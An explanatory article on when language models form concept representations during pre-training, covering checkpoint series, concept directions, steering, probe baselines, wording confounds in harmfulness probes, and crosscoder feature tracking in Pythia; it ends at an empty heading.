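# When language models form representations of concepts during pre-training

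## Checkpoints, concept directions and steering

Research on concept formation in language models examines when during training a model begins to represent concepts such as anger, harm or the capital of a country. Most studies of model internals use only the finished model. A few developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many points during training, so researchers can run the same test on each one and see when the result changes.

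When models form representations of concepts matters for how people audit and control them. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found that they could push a model towards malicious text with an internal direction that was already present after 0.22% of its training, and they argue that safety work should begin that early. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) could not steer a model towards anger until about 68% of the way through its training. The two studies used different models and tests, so comparing their results requires knowing what each test measures and in what units.

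### Pre-training and how to count it

Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of building a language model. The training program feeds in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. If a representation of anger forms, it is because it helps the model predict text, since nobody labels passages as angry or harmful. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training later turns it into an assistant.

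A training step is one adjustment of the model's weights, made using a batch of text. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a family of models on batches of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so one step covers 2,097,152 tokens and the full run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a newer open family from the research institute Ai2, gives about 4 million tokens per step for its model with 7 billion weights, and 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training. By step 5,000, Pythia has trained on about 10.5 billion tokens and OLMo 3 on about 21 billion, but this is 3.5% of the full run for Pythia and about 0.35% for OLMo 3.

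Token counts measure how much text has gone into the model, so they suit questions about how often a concept has occurred. Progress can also be measured as a share of the run. That share depends on when the developers chose to stop, but it is still informative because they plan the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) around the length of the run. For the 7-billion OLMo 3 model, the rate rises over the first 2,000 steps, or roughly 8 billion tokens, and has fallen to a tenth of its peak by the end. A representation may therefore change little late in training partly because the adjustments are small.

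Step numbers are the least reliable unit for comparing training progress, because the number of tokens per step can differ between models. EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, states in a model card that some of the models originally trained for 71,500 steps on batches of 4 million tokens, which it treats as equivalent to 143,000 steps on batches of 2 million.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights at one training step. It runs the same way as the finished model.

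### The residual stream and concept directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is the residual stream. The smallest Pythia model has 6 layers and uses 512 numbers per token, while the largest has 36 layers and uses 5,120. The values in the residual stream as the model processes a text are called activations. They differ from text to text, even though the weights within a checkpoint are fixed.

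One can picture each vector as a point in a space with as many dimensions as it has numbers. If angry and calm sentences produce different activations, their points should lie, on average, in different places, and the simplest way to find the difference is to subtract. Take texts with the concept and texts without it, average the activations of each group at one layer, and compute

v = m₊ − m₋

where m₊ is the mean with the concept and m₋ the mean without. The vector v is the concept direction. Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out. If the angry examples also happen to be shorter, or more often about traffic, then v contains some length and some traffic too. The averages also carry noise, and more of it when the examples are few.

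Studies differ in whether they take activations from text the checkpoint generates or from prepared text. Moskvoretskii et al. give the checkpoint a description of a character, malicious in one version and kind in the other, let it continue the text, and average the activations over the tokens it generates. They keep only continuations that a second language model scores as coherent and as showing the intended trait, so the method cannot work on a checkpoint that does not yet write intelligible sentences. She et al. instead run prepared texts through the model and take the activations at the last token. They compute the differences between matched pairs and extract the first principal component, which is the direction along which those differences vary most. This also gives one vector per layer, but it may differ from the vector obtained by subtracting the means.

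### Steering

A concept direction becomes a steering vector when a researcher adds it to the residual stream while the model is generating text. In an early example with language models, *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) searched for vectors that would each make GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, produce one exact sentence. They then averaged these vectors separately over 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp reviews, subtracted one mean from the other, and added the difference at various strengths. At 1.5 times the difference, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". At higher strengths, the output tended to repeat words.

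The strength needs a scale. Moskvoretskii and colleagues set it as a fraction of the typical length of the activations:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, and ‖v‖ is the length of v, so v / ‖v‖ has the direction of v and length 1. μ is the average length of activations at that layer in the model under test, and c is the steering strength.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. Texts with the concept average (3, 1) and texts without it average (1, 1), so the direction, which is the difference between these averages, is (2, 0). Dividing it by its length of 2 gives (1, 0). If residual stream vectors have a typical length of 10, a strength of 0.2 gives an edit of length 2, which adds (2, 0). A token at (6, 8) moves to (8, 8). The edit equals the original difference only because of the numbers in this example. At a checkpoint with a typical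 length of 20, the same strength would add (4, 0).

This matters for dating because activation lengths vary a great deal over pre-training, especially near the start. A push of fixed size could overwhelm the model at one checkpoint and barely affect it at another, and a researcher might mistake the change of scale for a change in the concept. She et al. used a fixed multiplier of 40 in the top ten layers at every checkpoint, so the two studies differed in their tests as well as their models. Even under the relative rule, one strength may not suit every checkpoint. For malice in OLMo 3, Moskvoretskii et al. could keep c at 0.5 throughout, a heavy push equal to half the length of a typical activation. In a second model, Apertus, that strength made the early checkpoints incoherent, so they used 0.2 up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 after that.

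Any push of that size may disturb the output, so a rise in angry text after steering does not show that the anger direction in particular caused it. To test this, the model is also steered with a control vector of the same length, at the same layer, that should carry no information about the concept. One kind of control points in a random direction. Another is computed from the original examples, but with each one randomly relabelled "with" or "without" before the subtraction. Steering success is the rise in the target behaviour over both the unsteered model and the control.

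### Probes, AUROC and cosine similarity

A probe is a small classifier that tests for a concept without altering the model. It takes the model's activations and estimates the probability that the concept is present. The usual kind, a logistic probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher fits the probe on some examples and tests it on others.

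The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random example with the concept higher than a random example without it. For example, if a probe for anger gives three angry sentences scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two calm ones 0.5 and 0.2, the angry sentence scores higher in five of the six possible angry-calm pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on how the examples are ranked, so it doesn't require a threshold for counting a sentence as angry.

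To compare concept directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1 whatever their lengths, perpendicular ones have 0, and opposite ones −1. The direction (2, 0) from the example has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). Pythia's model with 6.9 billion weights uses 4,096 numbers per token. Two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.3 is far more than coincidence would give. However, real activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions, and the directions of two unrelated concepts in one model can be more similar than random directions are. A better baseline is therefore the cosine with directions for other concepts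 from the same model.

### Readable, in use, and steerable

It takes separate evidence to show that a probe can find anger in a model's activations, that the model uses that information when it writes, and that adding the anger direction makes the text angrier. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) measures a corresponding quantity for each of these claims in Pythia. The first is the AUROC of a probe on the residual stream. The second is how well the cases are separated by the margin between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best alternative. The third is the change in that margin when the probe's direction is added to the activations, compared with random directions of the same length.

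The two-number example shows how a concept can be readable but not steerable. Suppose that the later layers use only the second number, and that texts with and without the concept differ in the first. A probe can tell the texts apart perfectly, but adding (2, 0) changes only the first number, so the output is unchanged. A real model has thousands of numbers per token, so there can be many differences that later layers don't use.

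Good answers from the model are evidence that it has the information and uses it, but not that it uses the particular direction the probe found. To show that, one would have to remove the direction and see whether the answers get worse. Steering does act on a chosen direction, but a large push can move activations to values that no ordinary text produces, and the output may then change through a mechanism the model does not otherwise use.

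A failed attempt at steering does not prove that the concept is absent, because the vector may have been added at the wrong layer. Subramani and colleagues found that GPT-2, which has 12 layers, reproduced target sentences almost perfectly when they added their sentence vectors in the middle layers, but reproduced almost nothing when they added them just before the output. Xun, and separately She and colleagues, report that the claims become true at different points in training, so a date for a concept has little meaning unless we know which claim was tested.

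### Onset and settling

"Crystallised" can mean that a concept has appeared or that it has stopped changing. The first is onset, the earliest tested checkpoint at which the concept passes a stated test. The second is settling, the stage after which the concept's direction changes little.

In OLMo 3, Moskvoretskii and colleagues obtained their first working vectors at about 0.22% of training, or some 13 billion tokens, but these had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of the run, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. The similarity to the final vectors then rose steadily. Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints also became more alike, even though the gaps between sampled checkpoints grew from a few billion tokens to more than a trillion. Longer gaps leave more room for change, so this is fairly good evidence that the vectors were settling, although the falling learning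 rate probably accounts for part of the increase in similarity.

Onset can be dated only as precisely as the checkpoint spacing allows. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested checkpoints at 8.4 billion and 13 billion tokens, and the first vectors became extractable somewhere between the two. They call their dates conservative because a trait may have a representation before the model writes well enough for their procedure to find it. In Apertus, they found working vectors at the first available checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens, which shows only that onset came earlier. Pythia's entire training run is about 300 billion tokens, so that checkpoint is equivalent to 70% of it.

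Researchers sometimes have to retrain a model because its published checkpoints are too far apart. In *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, teys7007 retrained one of the small Pythia models and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. The published checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart, were too sparse to resolve a period early in training when the model does worse than chance at picking the right one of two people in a sentence. In the new run, performance was lowest at step 2,850, between the published checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000.

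### The public checkpoint series

Four series supply most of the evidence on when concepts form.

| Series | Model sizes (weights) | Pre-training tokens | Earliest usable checkpoint | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | eight, from 70 million to 12 billion | about 300 billion | step 0 (untrained), then step 1 | doubling up to step 512, then every 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion and 32 billion | 5.93 trillion (7-billion model) | about 4 billion tokens; about 13 billion for persona vectors | about 4 billion tokens |
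| Apertus | 8 billion and 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 billion tokens (8-billion model) | about 210 billion tokens |
| CrystalCoder | 7 billion | progress given as a share of steps | about step 15,000 in the series of She and colleagues | 15,000 steps |

Pythia has 154 checkpoints for each model and the most detailed coverage of the first few hundred training steps. Biderman and colleagues trained every model size on the same text in the same order, and they published a tool that reconstructs the contents of each batch. Researchers can therefore compare a small and a large model after training on the same text, and check what that text was. By current standards, all the models are small and their training was short.

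Among those of the four that still have early checkpoints, OLMo 3 is the closest to current practice. Its 7-billion-parameter model trains on 5.93 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected text and task data, and then on 50 billion tokens with long documents. Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B* model card labels these stage 1, stage 2 and stage 3. The last two of the 17 checkpoints that Moskvoretskii and colleagues sampled, at 6 and 6.1 trillion tokens, fall in the later stages, where a change in a concept direction could come from the change of data.

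*Apertus* (2025) presents a Swiss family of models, which were trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in over 1,000 languages, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Because their training data differ from OLMo 3's, the Apertus models are useful for checking results from OLMo 3, but their first checkpoint comes too late to date anything that forms early. CrystalCoder, a model for writing code, comes from *LLM360* (2023), an initiative to publish everything about a model's training. She and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each CrystalCoder checkpoint on dialogues before testing it, so the dates they report apply to checkpoints with a little extra training.

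### Identical weights under different labels

All of this work assumes that a file labelled "step 1,000" contains the weights from step 1,000. That was false for one model in the Pythia suite, the one with 2.8 billion weights. Li (2026) compared five generations of that model's files in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*. Several generations exist partly because EleutherAI retrained the suite to remove inconsistencies in its settings and left the old models online, as its *Pythia-6.9B* model card explains. EleutherAI also trained each size twice, once on the standard text collection (the Pile) and once on a version without near-duplicates.

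The first two generations are sound. In the third, every checkpoint of both versions is a copy of the older run's final checkpoint. In the fourth and fifth, only the standard version is faulty. In the fifth, which is the current release, the fault depends on the file format. Weights stored in a single file are the same at every step and nearly identical to the weights of the version without duplicates at the end of its training. Weights split across several files change from step to step, but they are copies of that version's weights at the same step.

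A dating study that used the single files would, without any error message, find every concept already present at "step 0" and a cosine similarity of 1 between all checkpoints. It could then report that concepts form at once and never change. Xun caught the fault before collecting results by requiring the program to compute a hash of each weight file (a short fingerprint of its contents) and stop if two steps shared one. The file sizes look normal and the files load without errors, so those checks don't reveal the fault. Comparing hashes within one series would also miss the fault in the files in several parts, because they do differ from step to step. Detecting it there requires comparing the standard version with the other version.

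Li wrote that EleutherAI was repairing the files, so a result on this model also depends on when the files were downloaded, and a study should record the exact revision it used. Li also found evidence that the version labelled as deduplicated may have been trained on the standard Pile, a problem that file hashes would not reveal. In attempts to repeat that version's early training, the standard Pile consistently brought the weights closer to the published ones than the deduplicated text did. The differences were tiny, and Li calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive. If the model was trained on the standard Pile, anyone who relates its concepts to their frequency in the deduplicated Pile is counting in the wrong text.

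## Testing whether a checkpoint's activations contain a concept

With sound checkpoints, researchers can date a concept by fitting a new probe at each one and finding the first at which it works. At each checkpoint the training texts give a concept direction v, and each held-out text gets a score s from its activation h:

s = h · v

Plotting the AUROC of these scores against the amount of training shows when the probe begins to separate texts with the concept from texts without it. The texts are the same at every checkpoint, so a rise in the curve must come from changes in the model's weights. The height of the curve is harder to interpret, because the two groups of texts may differ in more than the concept.

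### Early studies across checkpoints

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, and saved about 62 checkpoints. They credit a 2020 study by Chiang and colleagues with starting this line of work. In the grammar tests that used a classifier, 97% of the improvement came within the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model took more than half of the run to get that close to its best score. On one reasoning test, the model scored best before training began, which suggests that a score at one checkpoint need not reflect anything the model has learned.

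*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fitted probes for toxicity, privacy, fairness and two other safety-related properties at 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project. Probe accuracy rose in the first part of training and then fluctuated. The paper concludes that models can already distinguish these concepts early in pre-training. High accuracy supports that conclusion only if probes fitted to an untrained network do badly on the same texts.

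### Harmful prompts in OLMo 3

A 2026 study of harmfulness directions in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model shows how badly this can go wrong. The researchers used 39 checkpoints. The first ten are 1,000 steps apart, from step 0 to step 9,000. Later checkpoints are 10,000 and then 100,000 steps apart, and the last four are the finished base model and three post-trained versions.

The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a collection sorted by type of harm, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers used seven BeaverTails categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Each category had 1,000 training prompts and up to 150 test prompts, matched with equal numbers of harmless prompts. An eighth set mixed all seven categories to represent harm in general.

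For each category and checkpoint, the researchers used the difference of means at layer 15 as the concept direction. They chose this layer because the general-harm direction had its highest AUROC there in the post-trained assistant. Layer 15 therefore suits the end of training, but an early checkpoint might represent the same information better in another layer.

AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialisation. Taken at face value, this would mean the model represented harmfulness at step 0, before it had trained on any text.

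### Why an untrained network can score well

Before training, each token in the vocabulary has a random vector, which has no meaning but is the same each time the token occurs. The residual stream starts from this vector, so the activations contain the token's identity even when the layers have random weights.

Suppose, to simplify, that a prompt's activation is the average of its tokens' vectors. The concept direction is then

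v = Σ (p₊(w) − p₋(w)) e(w)

where e(w) is the random vector of token w, p₊(w) is the token's share of the harmful training text, and p₋(w) is its share of the harmless text. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a new prompt's score depends almost entirely on tokens that also occur in the training prompts. If "steal" makes up 1% of the harmful text and 0.1% of the harmless text, each "steal" in a new prompt raises its score. The probe is in effect counting words, and that requires no representation of theft.

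A probe trained on many labelled examples can make an untrained network appear to represent concepts it hasn't learned. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word. On labelling parts of speech, classifiers fitted to an untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of those fitted to the best trained one. Classifiers could also identify neighbouring words more accurately from the untrained LSTM than from any trained one. But when the classifiers had only 1% of the labelled sentences to learn from, those fitted to the untrained LSTM did worse than those fitted to every trained one. Zhang and Bowman attribute this to classifiers memorising combinations of words and their labels when they have plenty of examples.

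*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests whether a probe does significantly better on a trained network than on untrained ones. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. In the paper's example, a probe classified film reviews as positive or negative using the activations of BERT, another model that fills in missing words. The probe beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but it was not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The gap between the trained and untrained networks widened in later layers, and BERT may still represent sentiment, but the probe's accuracy was not good evidence that it does.

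To run the test, a researcher fits the same kind of probe on B untrained networks and computes

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where k is the number of untrained networks that score at least as high as the trained one. With 100 untrained networks the smallest possible p is about 0.01, and with 20 it is about 0.05. A published series contains only one step 0. Used alone, it cannot give a p below 0.5, though it can still expose a gross problem such as the one in OLMo 3. Further untrained networks are cheap to make because they need no training.

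A random baseline also depends on which weights are random. In the second-smallest Pythia model, the same paper kept the trained token vectors, randomised the layers, and fitted probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes on the output of the random layers explained about 38%. This baseline measures what the trained layers add to the trained token vectors. To track when a concept forms from the start of training, the baseline needs random token vectors too.

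### Wording as a source of false positives

A classifier that counts words can tell two groups of prompts apart only if the groups use different words, as prompts from separate collections usually do. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested harmfulness probes in finished models. The probes exceeded 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the collections they were trained on, and a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, without a language model, mostly exceeded 95%.

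The probes performed far worse on harmful prompts from other collections. One fitted to Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights dropped from 99.4% to 0% when tested on HarmBench, where it labelled every harmful prompt harmless. The threshold may explain part of such a drop, since a change of style can lower all the scores. AUROC would avoid that problem, but it needs both harmful and harmless prompts in the same test.

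Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o changed the phrasing too, the probes labelled 83–100% of the prompts correctly. They also mislabelled 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked the models whether prompts were harmful, at least 96% of the answers were correct. The models could therefore tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes were detecting something else.

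The OLMo 3 researchers looked for the same shortcut across training. They had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words with the same meaning, then scored the rewritten prompts with the original directions. In some categories, early AUROC fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed near the maximum even at step 0, so the rewriting must have left some cue in place. The rewriting instructions may be partly responsible, because they required the harmful prompts, but not the harmless ones, to match the training prompts in average length and punctuation. The curves also became much rougher, with sudden jumps near steps 80,000 and 200,000 and at changes of training stage, so an onset date read from them would depend heavily on the chosen threshold.

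Changing the source of the test prompts did not solve the problem either. AUROC was still high at some early checkpoints when the harmful prompts came from MaliciousInstruct and the harmless ones from several other collections. The researchers then used Wang and colleagues' data, which pairs harmful prompts with harmless versions of them. When the harmless versions kept the original sentence structure, the untrained network scored near chance and AUROC rose fairly steadily over training. High early scores returned when the harmless versions also had new phrasing. Sentence form, as well as vocabulary, can therefore produce a false positive at a checkpoint that has learned little or nothing.

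Even the closely matched pairs don't rule out a probe that only detects individual words, since "bomb" and "bread" are different words. Pre-training may give "bomb" a vector close to those of other weapon words in BeaverTails. A probe could then become more accurate at later checkpoints by detecting dangerous words, without detecting whether the request is dangerous.

### Controls for a dating claim

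A claim about when a concept first appears needs an untrained baseline, test pairs with matched wording, and test data from a source not used to fit the probe. In OLMo 3, scores at early checkpoints stayed high when new test data was the only control. A researcher can use an untrained baseline to work out how much of the score to discount, but not whether the rest reflects the concept. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tests whether models represent who did what to whom in a sentence, and credits pre-training only with the gap between a trained model's score and that of an untrained model of the same design.

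Another control is to train probes on shuffled labels. The OLMo 3 researchers randomly shuffled the "safe" and "unsafe" labels in the training data 20 times, fitted a direction each time, and tested it on correctly labelled prompts. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. At later checkpoints, though, single runs could score very high or very low. This is probably because the activations for harmful and harmless prompts are far apart by then, so a slight excess of harmful prompts in one shuffled group is enough to point the direction along the line between them. Whether the score is high or low depends on which group has the excess. A real result should therefore be compared with the whole spread of shuffled results rather than with a single run.

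Shuffling the labels cannot reveal whether a probe relies on wording, because it breaks the link between labels and words as well as the link between labels and harm. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced arbitrary labels that a probe must learn without help from what the model knows. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses this method for parts of speech. It gives each word one random label everywhere the word occurs, so "walk" might always count as an adverb. A probe can succeed on this control task only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

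The same idea works with AUROC and with other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines internal states from different positions in a model's written reasoning, where position alone predicts part of the result. One of its controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another, so position alone does not explain their performance. For harmfulness, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels only among prompts with the same sentence structure, which requires harmful and harmless examples of each structure.

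### Whether early scores can reflect real learning

A high AUROC at step 0 can't reflect learning, because training hasn't begun. Early dates could still be right, since a model may learn a great deal by step 4,000 even if the probe could use a shortcut at step 0. The shortcut may even hide that learning, because an AUROC that starts at 0.9 has little room to rise. In the OLMo 3 study, a probe for truthfulness, fitted to statements about cities, started well below its maximum and rose during pre-training. The high start for harmfulness therefore isn't inevitable and is probably due to the choice of texts.

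*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested probes on texts that are hard to separate using an untrained network's activations. The texts were pairs that differ in one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The study used 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps, or about 76 billion tokens, of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Average probe accuracy rose from 0.59 at step 0 to 0.94 at step 4,000, after roughly 8 billion tokens, so the model learned something very early that made these sentences easier to separate.

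The moral probe may have learned mostly about words. A word-counting classifier reached 0.86 accuracy on the moral pairs, 0.80 on pairs that differ in sentiment and 0.59 on pairs that differ in grammar. The apparent onset, when a probe passed 0.70 accuracy, came earlier for pairs that were easier to separate by their words. It came at step 1,000 for the moral pairs, 2,000 for sentiment and 6,000 for grammar.

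Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 further pairs in which the morality of an act depends on its context. For example, a woman lies to her parents to "protect" her brother or to "humiliate" him, and a man gives bread to a "hungry" stranger or a "wealthy" one. The pairs followed four patterns. He trained each probe on three patterns and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of the deciding words with the other three. Accuracy was 0.55 at step 0, 0.67 at step 2,000 and about 0.82 by step 9,000, while word counting scored 0.60 on the same kind of test.

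This is good evidence of learning between roughly 4 and 19 billion tokens, because neither random vectors nor word counts could carry over to new words in this way. It is weaker evidence that the model represents morality itself. "Protect" and "innocent" are more pleasant words than "humiliate" and "guilty", so a direction for pleasantness would transfer to many of the pairs. But that direction should do badly on the bread example, where the less pleasant word marks the better act.

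After step 4,000, accuracy on the one-word pairs stayed almost flat, so it could not show whether the representation was still changing. To find out, Reblitz-Richardson added noise to the activations and measured how much it took to bring accuracy below 0.6. That amount fell from about 18 at step 4,000 to about 5 at step 36,000, mostly because the scale of the activations changed. After he corrected for scale, it hardly changed.

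The OLMo 3 researchers tested directions from one checkpoint on the activations of others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 separated harmful from harmless prompts throughout pre-training but did worse after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 onward (roughly 330 billion tokens) worked on both later pre-training checkpoints and post-trained ones, and those from about step 100,000 onward also had modest steering effects on the post-trained assistant. The separation tests, scored by AUROC, used the original BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts, so the directions may have become stable partly because they track stable differences in wording. Even the direction from step 0, before any training, eventually scored well on later checkpoints.

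### Why the harm categories move together

In the original test, the AUROC curves of all seven categories nearly coincided throughout training. The researchers infer that the curves changed because the model's whole activation space was reorganising, and not because the model was learning about each kind of harm separately. The harmless prompts support this view, since their mean activation shifted at the same checkpoints as the means for the harmful prompts. The activations within every group also drew closer together during training.

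AUROC rises when the scores within each group are less spread out, even if the direction between the groups stays the same. For two normally distributed groups of scores whose means are 2 apart, AUROC is about 0.76 if each group has a standard deviation of 2, and more than 0.99 if each has a standard deviation of 0.5. A general decrease in spread could therefore improve the probes for all seven categories at once.

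The design of the test offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. Each category's direction can be written as

v_k = (m_B − m_A) + (m_k − m_B)

where m_k is the mean for category k, m_B is the mean for all the BeaverTails prompts, and m_A is the mean for the Alpaca prompts. The first term, the difference between the two collections, is the same for every category. If it is much larger than the second term, the seven curves will move together whatever the model learns about violence or privacy in particular. Rewording the prompts did pull the categories apart, which suggests that shared wording had produced some of the agreement.

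*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) found similar scores in a finished model. Its probes for many harm subcategories had a mean AUROC of about 0.97, with no significant difference between subcategories. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for subcategories to differ.

The directions did not merge in OLMo 3. Those for violence, drugs, financial crime and non-violent crime stayed fairly close to one another, while privacy remained the furthest from the rest. Some of this arrangement was visible at step 0, before any training, so it could only have come from the texts. The largest changes came before step 100,000. A probe that separates violence prompts from privacy prompts would better test whether the model learns categories at different times, because both sets come from BeaverTails and differences between the two collections would not affect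 the result.

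## Tracking individual features across checkpoints

A probe can show when a concept forms only if a researcher has already chosen that concept, and the result depends on the texts chosen to represent it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them for each token. It needs no labels or list of concepts. Each direction, together with its pattern of activity, is called a feature. Researchers read the texts on which a feature is active and try to work out what it responds to. One feature might be active on plural nouns and another on prepositions.

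For an activation x, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f holds the activity of every feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Column i of W_dec is the decoder vector of feature i, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstructed activation x̂. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on feature activity, and the penalty keeps most entries of f at zero for any given token.

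### Why separate dictionaries are hard to match

Fitting a separate dictionary to each checkpoint and comparing them is not a reliable way to follow features through training. The numbering within a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 500 at one checkpoint is unrelated to feature 500 at the next. Comparing directions doesn't solve the problem, because the model's own directions rotate as it trains. Many different dictionaries can also rebuild the same activations about equally well. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* that even two dictionaries trained on the same activations and data can end up with different features. If a feature has no counterpart in the next dictionary, the model may have lost it, or the second dictionary may have divided up the activations differently.

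One remedy is to match features by what they respond to. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) ran the same 20,000 tokens through every checkpoint and paired features whose activity across those tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. This method doesn't assume that any feature continues from one checkpoint to the next, but whenever the checkpoints' dictionaries disagree, it counts one feature as disappearing and another as appearing.

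### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by training one dictionary on several checkpoints at once. Each token goes through every checkpoint c, which gives a set of activations x_c, and the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc,c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec,c f + b_dec,c

Every checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, but they all share one list of feature activities f. Feature 500 is therefore active on the same tokens at every checkpoint, while its decoder vector can change in both direction and length. The basic loss is

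L = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖d_i,c‖

where d_i,c is the decoder vector of feature i at checkpoint c, and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The penalty includes the decoder's length because training could otherwise shrink every f_i and lengthen the decoders to compensate. If a feature doesn't help to rebuild the activations of an early checkpoint, any decoder length there only adds to the loss, so training pushes that length towards zero. This is why researchers read the length as the strength of the feature at that checkpoint.

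Suppose a feature has decoder lengths of 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0 at three checkpoints. On a token where its activity is 5, it adds vectors of length 0.5, 4 and 5 to the rebuilt activations and 5 × (0.1 + 0.8 + 1.0) × λ = 9.5λ to the penalty. The feature is almost absent at the first checkpoint and has most of its final strength by the second. With a threshold of 0.3, its onset is the second checkpoint. The lengths don't show whether its direction has settled by then, because the decoder vectors at the second and third checkpoints could still be perpendicular.

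### Feature onset in Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000, and took activations from a middle layer. Their largest dictionary for the small model had 98,304 features, and the one for the large model had 32,768. They rescaled the activations to the same average length at every checkpoint so that a general growth in activations would not look like growth in the features.

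This version of the crosscoder also switches a feature off at a checkpoint when its activation times its decoder length falls below a learned threshold. Under this rule, features that are effectively inactive keep a small positive decoder length, so a length such as 0.1 may mean the feature is absent.

To check that decoder length measures a feature's strength, Ge and colleagues fitted probes at each checkpoint to predict where the feature was active. Probe error and decoder length had an average correlation of −0.87, so a feature tended to be easier to read from a checkpoint's activations when its decoder was longer at that checkpoint.

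Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the untrained network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. These probably reflect the same token vectors that let probes succeed at step 0. The others, which the paper calls emergent features, mostly began to form around step 1,000, after about 2.1 billion tokens or 0.7% of the run, though some appeared only late in training. The timing is approximate because the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000.

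Most features also changed direction around step 1,000, and their decoder vectors from before and after that step were nearly perpendicular. The vectors then rotated more slowly and stayed clearly similar to their final direction. Once formed, features usually lasted. Most emergent features had a decoder length above 0.3 in more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints are from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed then would have to exceed 0.3 at nearly all of them to pass 60%.

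The same pattern appeared in two more training runs of the small model with different random seeds, in a version of GPT-2, and when the crosscoder was trained on text from a different collection. Halving the number of checkpoints lowered the time resolution but otherwise made little difference. In the first two layers of the small model, however, most features were present from the start.

### Features that form later

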